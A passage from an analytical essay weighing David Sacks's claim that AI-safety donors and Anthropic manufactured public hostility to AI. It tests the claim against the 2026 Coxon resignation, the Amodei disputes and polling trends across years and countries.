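Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021 and Moskovitz also invested, so it isn't absurd for Sacks to treat the two groups as allies. But evidence for one theory isn't automatically evidence for the other. Moskovitz's grants can't show that Amodei wants to crush startups, and a self-serving clause in an Anthropic proposal wouldn't show that anybody bought public opinion.

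Sacks's best example concerns open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, he objected to people calling Chinese open models "tainted" by stolen intellectual property. He said that American companies build on these models. The AI startup Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, for instance, had both taken the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data. Developers can run the downloaded models on their own machines without sending anything to China. Sacks said that scaring developers off these models would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open source, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition".

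Anthropic sells access to closed models, so free alternatives do threaten its business, and restricting them would do it little harm. These are the incentives one would expect in a case of regulatory capture. But whether the Chinese developers stole anything doesn't depend on who would benefit from a restriction.

### August 2026: who frightened the public?

The argument peaked in August 2026. Zuckerberg had just published a long, hopeful essay about AI that criticised some other developers for their gloom. The investor Gavin Baker then blamed Amodei on the All-In podcast for the public's dislike of AI. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026) gives a full account of what followed.

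Baker said several people he trusted had told him that Amodei had predicted Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called this "hubristic" and repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself hadn't denied it. That is fair, but a secondhand remark from unnamed people is weak evidence.

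Baker also made a complaint about Amodei that doesn't require a plot. He thought Amodei's warnings had turned people against AI and encouraged them to oppose data centers, which made business harder for AI companies and put America's lead at risk. He wanted Amodei to be more positive.

The two versions are hard to reconcile. Anthropic needs data centers as much as its rivals do, so if its warnings are stopping people from building them, spreading fear to win favourable rules would also hurt Anthropic. Sacks could say that Anthropic misjudged the side effects, but the more damage Baker attributes to the warnings, the less they look like a sophisticated strategy.

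Amodei answered at length on X. On regulatory capture, he said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading AI companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies whose revenue or training spending is below a set level, and others apply only to the most advanced models. This is a good answer for small startups, but it is less reassuring to anyone who wants to release a very capable open model for free, because the rules could cover that model. Amodei said he wanted to "leave room" for open models while dealing with their particular risks, and much would depend on how lawmakers wrote the rules.

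He denied that he or any other AI leader was the main cause of the public's mood. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust," he wrote. *美国年轻人为何越来越讨厌AI* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese digest of reporting by Wired, summarises his argument that ordinary people don't trust companies, the government or the technology industry, and suspect all of them of using new inventions against the public. He argued that this distrust had built up over many years and that AI was only its latest object. He didn't think "a glitzy marketing campaign" would help. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises, such as curing cancer.

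Amodei has an interest here too, since his explanation clears him of blame. It also doesn't explain why people who distrust big institutions in general are angry about AI in particular. Wired's reporters looked for the reason in what AI was already doing to jobs, schools, artists and the places where companies put data centers. Someone who had just lost work to a chatbot wouldn't care much about Amodei's warnings or his undelivered cures.

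Sacks returned to regulation, saying a federal AI agency would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait for approval while China, with no such constraint, pulled ahead. The Fortune newsletter that covered the dispute sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite the many rules they must follow. China also has some AI laws, including stricter ones on labelling AI-generated content.

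Sacks then wrote that Amodei believes the most advanced AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's own side believes it is "too powerful to centralize". Both men therefore think AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and Sacks explains their disagreement more clearly here than in his writing about billionaires.

### A resignation in September

On 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence, and he accused the labs of "gambling with our lives".

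The thread got 169 million views within five days, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). That was 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, which was big news in 2024. Colleagues called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. According to paddo, Amodei also largely sided with Coxon, but he then published a plan for Anthropic to keep developing AI. Coxon told CBS News in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* that the development of AI didn't look so different from "Terminator".

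Sacks and his All-In co-hosts suggested that week that the backlash was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation). Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that they linked it to the election season and to open-source AI's growing threat to the big labs. Sacks then told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

On Monday 14 September Trump joined in with a string of posts on Truth Social. He called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a hoax and compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments (Stan 2026, *‘I am the Hoax Buster’*). He also blamed Democrats for stoking the panic and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and assured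 the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him.

By 16 September, Sacks was suggesting that Coxon's resignation had itself been "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

The timing does look convenient, since Coxon posted eight weeks before the midterm elections, and within hours a senior colleague had endorsed him and a news site had covered his post. But researchers at AI companies spend a lot of time on X, and a safety researcher who already agreed with Coxon didn't need instructions to endorse him. The election and the competition from open models are possible motives, but to show that somebody planned the resignation, Sacks would need evidence such as a payment or messages arranging it beforehand.

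What Anthropic's staff said would also be a strange thing for the company to script. If it staged a resignation to win favorable rules, it would have to want those rules badly enough to let its own people tell the world that it was behaving irresponsibly and had no plan.

Trump's version of the story doesn't fit with Sacks's. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thinks regulation would make Anthropic richer by bankrupting everyone else. The same rules can't both bankrupt Anthropic and make it richer. Trump evidently meant his question to raise suspicion, but one answer is that the executives believe what they are saying.

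Sacks asked a better question that Monday: why do AI companies need the government's permission to slow down? *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presented this as exposing a bluff. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone gives the lead to a less careful rival, and that competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. A law requiring a slowdown would bind them all at once. Still, no law obliges Anthropic to train its next model, and a company that says its product might kill everyone ought to explain why it keeps building it. Sacks thought somebody had staged Coxon's resignation, but Coxon was making much the same complaint.

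## Does the evidence show that the backlash was manufactured?

If safety donors had produced Americans' dislike of AI, as Sacks says, people would mostly fear the things those donors warn about. Their fear would have grown in the years and countries in which the donors were spending, and reading the warnings would change people's minds. Existing polls can check most of this, and they also provide evidence on the weaker claim that the donors drew attention to fears people already had.

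### What people say worries them

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% expected more (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). In Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University, which asks about the next ten years, the share expecting job losses rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026, *Americans Cool Toward AI*).

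People also worry about what AI will do to education and relationships, subjects that seldom come up in arguments about superintelligence. In March 2026, 64% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% in April 2025. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) reports that 72% of 1,690 adults surveyed on 18 and 19 June agreed that AI threatens human connection and authentic relationships. That figure is probably a little high, because people tend to agree with statements put to them in surveys.

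Pew had also surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure and 63% thought it was advancing too quickly. They also report that 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected it to be good. Respondents were less pessimistic about its effect on themselves, which 31% expected to be bad and 23% expected to be good. Sacks could use that gap to argue that the backlash was manufactured, because people are often more pessimistic about the country than about their own lives when they learn about the country from the news, as they are with crime.

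Objections to data centers are more practical. When Gallup polled people from 2 to 18 March, 71% opposed an AI data center in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a local nuclear plant. In April it asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, half mentioned the resources the centers use, especially water and energy. Others mentioned pollution, traffic or higher bills, and most of the few remaining answers were about fears of AI itself.

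Extinction is harder to measure, because the answer depends heavily on the question:

- When Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken from 29 May to 3 June, 27% had said it was likely that AI would drive humanity extinct.
- Politico surveyed 2,064 adults, according to Express News' *63 فیصد امریکی سمجھتے ہیں کہ اے آئی انسانیت کے ختم کرسکتی* (2026), and published the results in mid-September. It found that 63% saw a risk of AI destroying humanity, a risk that The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes as "moderate".
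- Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

These results don't contradict each other, because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. But they weaken Adelstein's defence of the donors, that ordinary people's fears aren't the ones billionaires talk about, because many people have heard the extinction warning and take it seriously. Still, when Quinnipiac made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. An earlier survey, reported in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, asked about technology in general. Only 41% worried that it would end the human race, while 83% worried about privacy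 and 79% about children's development.

The most awkward poll for Sacks did not ask about catastrophe. In November 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI companies present as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 65% rejected a world without work, while 20% welcomed it. Most also viewed a future run by AI negatively, and 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Removing the danger of extinction would not win these people over, because they dislike what would happen if the companies succeeded.

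Blue Rose does a lot of work for Democrats. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) attacked an earlier report from the firm, Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), as a party messaging document. The last slide of that earlier report covered which rhetoric about AI "increases support for Democrats". ITIF is a think tank that takes money from technology companies, but the slide is a good reason to compare Blue Rose's numbers with other polls. The 58% looks uncertain. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. However, the fear of losing work appears in polls regardless of who conducts them.

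### When opinion moved

Pew has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited. Gallup has asked since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good. These are the percentages who gave the gloomy answer:

| Year | McClain and Park (Pew), all adults | McClain and Park (Pew), ages 18–29 | Gallup, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | not asked |
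| 2022 | 38 | 29 | not asked |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 40 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 31 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 31 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 39 |

The jump between 2022 and 2023 is the best polling evidence for Sacks's view. In the spring of 2023, Hinton left Google and prominent researchers signed open letters about extinction, with a good deal of help from donor-funded groups. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so tens of millions of people encountered the technology and the warnings within a few months of each other. Nobody can tell from these two surveys whether the technology or the warnings made people more worried.

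The later polling is harder for him to explain. The donors kept spending, but Pew's overall figure hardly moved for three years and Gallup's fell by nine points. If their money had been driving opinion against AI, Americans would probably not have warmed to it, or even stopped cooling, during that time.

Opinion then soured again in 2026, mostly among the young. Gallup's figure for adults under 30 rose from 36% to 47% in a year, while Pew's figure for people aged 50 to 64 has fallen from 59% in 2023 to 47%. Young adults are also the ones looking for a first job, and the share of them expecting AI to reduce employment rose by 13 points in Gallup's survey over the same year. They also spend more time online and would see more of any campaign, so the age difference alone doesn't show whether a campaign caused the shift. But anyone who attributes it to a campaign about extinction would still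 have to explain why young adults became so much more worried about work.

The turn against data centers came even later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, says that Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all dated it to February and March 2026, when opinion went from an even three-way split to majority opposition. But Gallup first asked about data centers in March, so it couldn't have measured a change. Still, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year, according to Data Center Watch.

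The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center measured the change better, because it questioned nearly all the same people both times. Its *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% among 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July. (The spring figure is far below Gallup's 71% partly because Annenberg let people answer "neither".) Over the same months, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose only from 65% to 68% (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). So people's views changed much more on local data centers than on AI policy, which is what safety donors pay for.

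Years of warnings may have made the public more likely to turn against AI, but if those warnings could take effect after one year or after ten, that explanation would fit any trend in public opinion.

### What a warning can do

Experiments avoid the problem of timing by showing a warning to some people and not to others. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three in 2025, with a total of 10,800 participants. Some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some read about harms it was already causing, such as bias and misinformation, and others read about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern in every group.

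This supports Sacks's argument, because it shows that messages about existential risk can shift opinion on it. But reading a few headlines in a survey is different from hearing a claim in a debate where the other side responds, and experiments like these usually measure the effect within minutes. They also provide no evidence that talk of extinction is why people dislike data centers or fear for their jobs.

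Coxon's resignation came closer to a real-world test. According to Johnston, Blue Rose found that the salience of AI, meaning how much the subject matters to voters, rose more in a week than in the whole of the previous year. Salience can rise without any change in opinion, so this doesn't by itself show that a belief was manufactured. Suppose a woman tells a pollster in August that AI will probably wipe out humanity, but that the issues that matter most to her are rent and her son's school. After a week of headlines, she is thinking about AI more and adds it to her list, but she gives the same answer about extinction.

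Many people were like her. In Jain's poll, three months before the resignation, a quarter of all voters thought extinction caused by AI was likely but didn't put AI among their top two issues. Only 6% of voters ranked it that high. At the end of September, 53% of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed since March.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) does report a change, based on a poll taken from 18 to 21 September. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how much they worried that AI would wipe out humanity, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. By September 2026 the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending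 humanity*. If donors' money caused the rise, it swayed only one side, and the effort to reach conservatives that so annoys Sacks has had no visible result. Ordinary partisanship explains the split at least as well. The president's party had taken up AI as a cause, and its opponents grew more suspicious of it.

Coxon was also far from the first to say these things. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post reached roughly a million people, a tiny fraction of Coxon's audience. Lichtenberg suggests that the fights over data centers had made people readier to listen to Coxon. He also refers to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, and they keep hearing it because it seems plausible. A cascade can spread a true warning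 as easily as a false one, but it can also make agreement look wider than it is, so some of September's alarm may fade.

Drawing attention to a fear is still a form of power, because politicians who would otherwise ignore the fear act on it when many voters write to them about it. A donor who pays to keep a subject in the news may therefore change the law without changing anyone's mind. If Sacks claimed only that, his position would be much easier to defend.

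He would also have to assign some of the blame to AI executives. In jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun notes that one of Bernie Sanders's viral videos against AI consists largely of AI executives talking. She also recalls telling AI safety people in early 2025 that she was interested in AI's effect on work, and being told, "I don't worry much about short-term harms." People with that view seem unlikely to have organised a revolt over jobs. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) likewise blames chief executives, who spent years alternating between predictions of extinction and mass unemployment. This explanation is close to Gavin Baker's complaint about Amodei and doesn't depend on secret funding.

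### The Dutch problem

Sacks's figures for China and the United States come from the polling company Ipsos. In the spring of 2024 it asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and Stanford University's AI Index publicised the results in 2025. In China 83% said yes, compared with 39% in the United States. But only 40% said yes in Canada, and 36% in the Netherlands. Nobody has suggested that Dustin Moskovitz spent heavily to make the Dutch afraid of AI. The protest group PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023, but the Dutch figure was even lower, at 33%, in Ipsos results published in 2022.

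The earlier results weaken Sacks's argument more than the Dutch results do. Ipsos published that first round in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, when few people outside the field had heard of the idea that AI could cause human extinction. The Chinese figure was 78% and the American figure was 35%. The gap was 43 points before the publicity campaign and 44 points after it.

Between the two surveys, approval rose by ten points in Germany and France, eight in Canada and Britain, and four in the United States. Sacks could argue that donors held down approval in America, and the smaller rise there is consistent with that. But the difference is much smaller than the effect he described at Davos, and America and Germany differ in many other ways.

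Pew found something similar with a different question. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) notes that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. Italians were about as concerned as Americans, at around 50%, though Italy isn't a centre of AI safety funding. South Koreans were the least concerned, at 16%, but they live in a rich democracy with a free press and could have read the same warnings.

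The explanation for the pattern is not obvious. People who have watched technology make their country rich within a generation may expect more from it. Ipsos also warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, and some may hesitate to criticise something their government is promoting. To show that donors explain the pattern, Sacks would need spending figures for each country and some evidence that fear rises with spending, but the few countries he left out suggest that it doesn't.

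### Who is paying whom

The safety side has probably spent more in total, but the accelerationists had the bigger election fund. Weiss-Blatt's total of more than $1 billion for AI safety covers many years and includes technical research. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million for politics, committed by Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, in February 2026. Sun visited Washington that month and concluded from what she heard that all the money was on one side and all the people on the other.

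Johnston concludes from a study of posts on X that Sacks's charge of running a messaging campaign fits the accusers as well as it fits their targets. Using AI tools to run keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 posts and from them identified dozens of accounts that were attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". Each had been in use for a long time, and its use spiked straight after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, the All-In podcast, Andreessen's firm or political groups, including Leading the Future.

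Johnston isn't neutral, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies over safety. He also searched for accounts making these attacks, so his sample can't show how common the attacks were on X. The spike after a huge news story could have happened because many people were annoyed by the same thing on the same day. The links to funders are better evidence than the timing, but two people can share a funder without one taking instructions from the other. Johnston himself found that some of the loudest commentators had no known industry ties, and he even found a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

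### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November 2026. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, but the AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That roughly fits Jain's 6%, even allowing for the surge of interest in September.

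Transformer also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety ones did well. This is weak evidence of what the public thinks about AI, because Democrats won nearly everywhere that year and a group's record depended a good deal on how many Democrats it had backed. It is better evidence about whether money can sway public opinion. The accelerationists had one of the largest funds in the election and a friendly president, but Americans didn't come to like AI any better. If money swayed opinion as easily as Sacks believes, his own side could have used it to make AI more popular.
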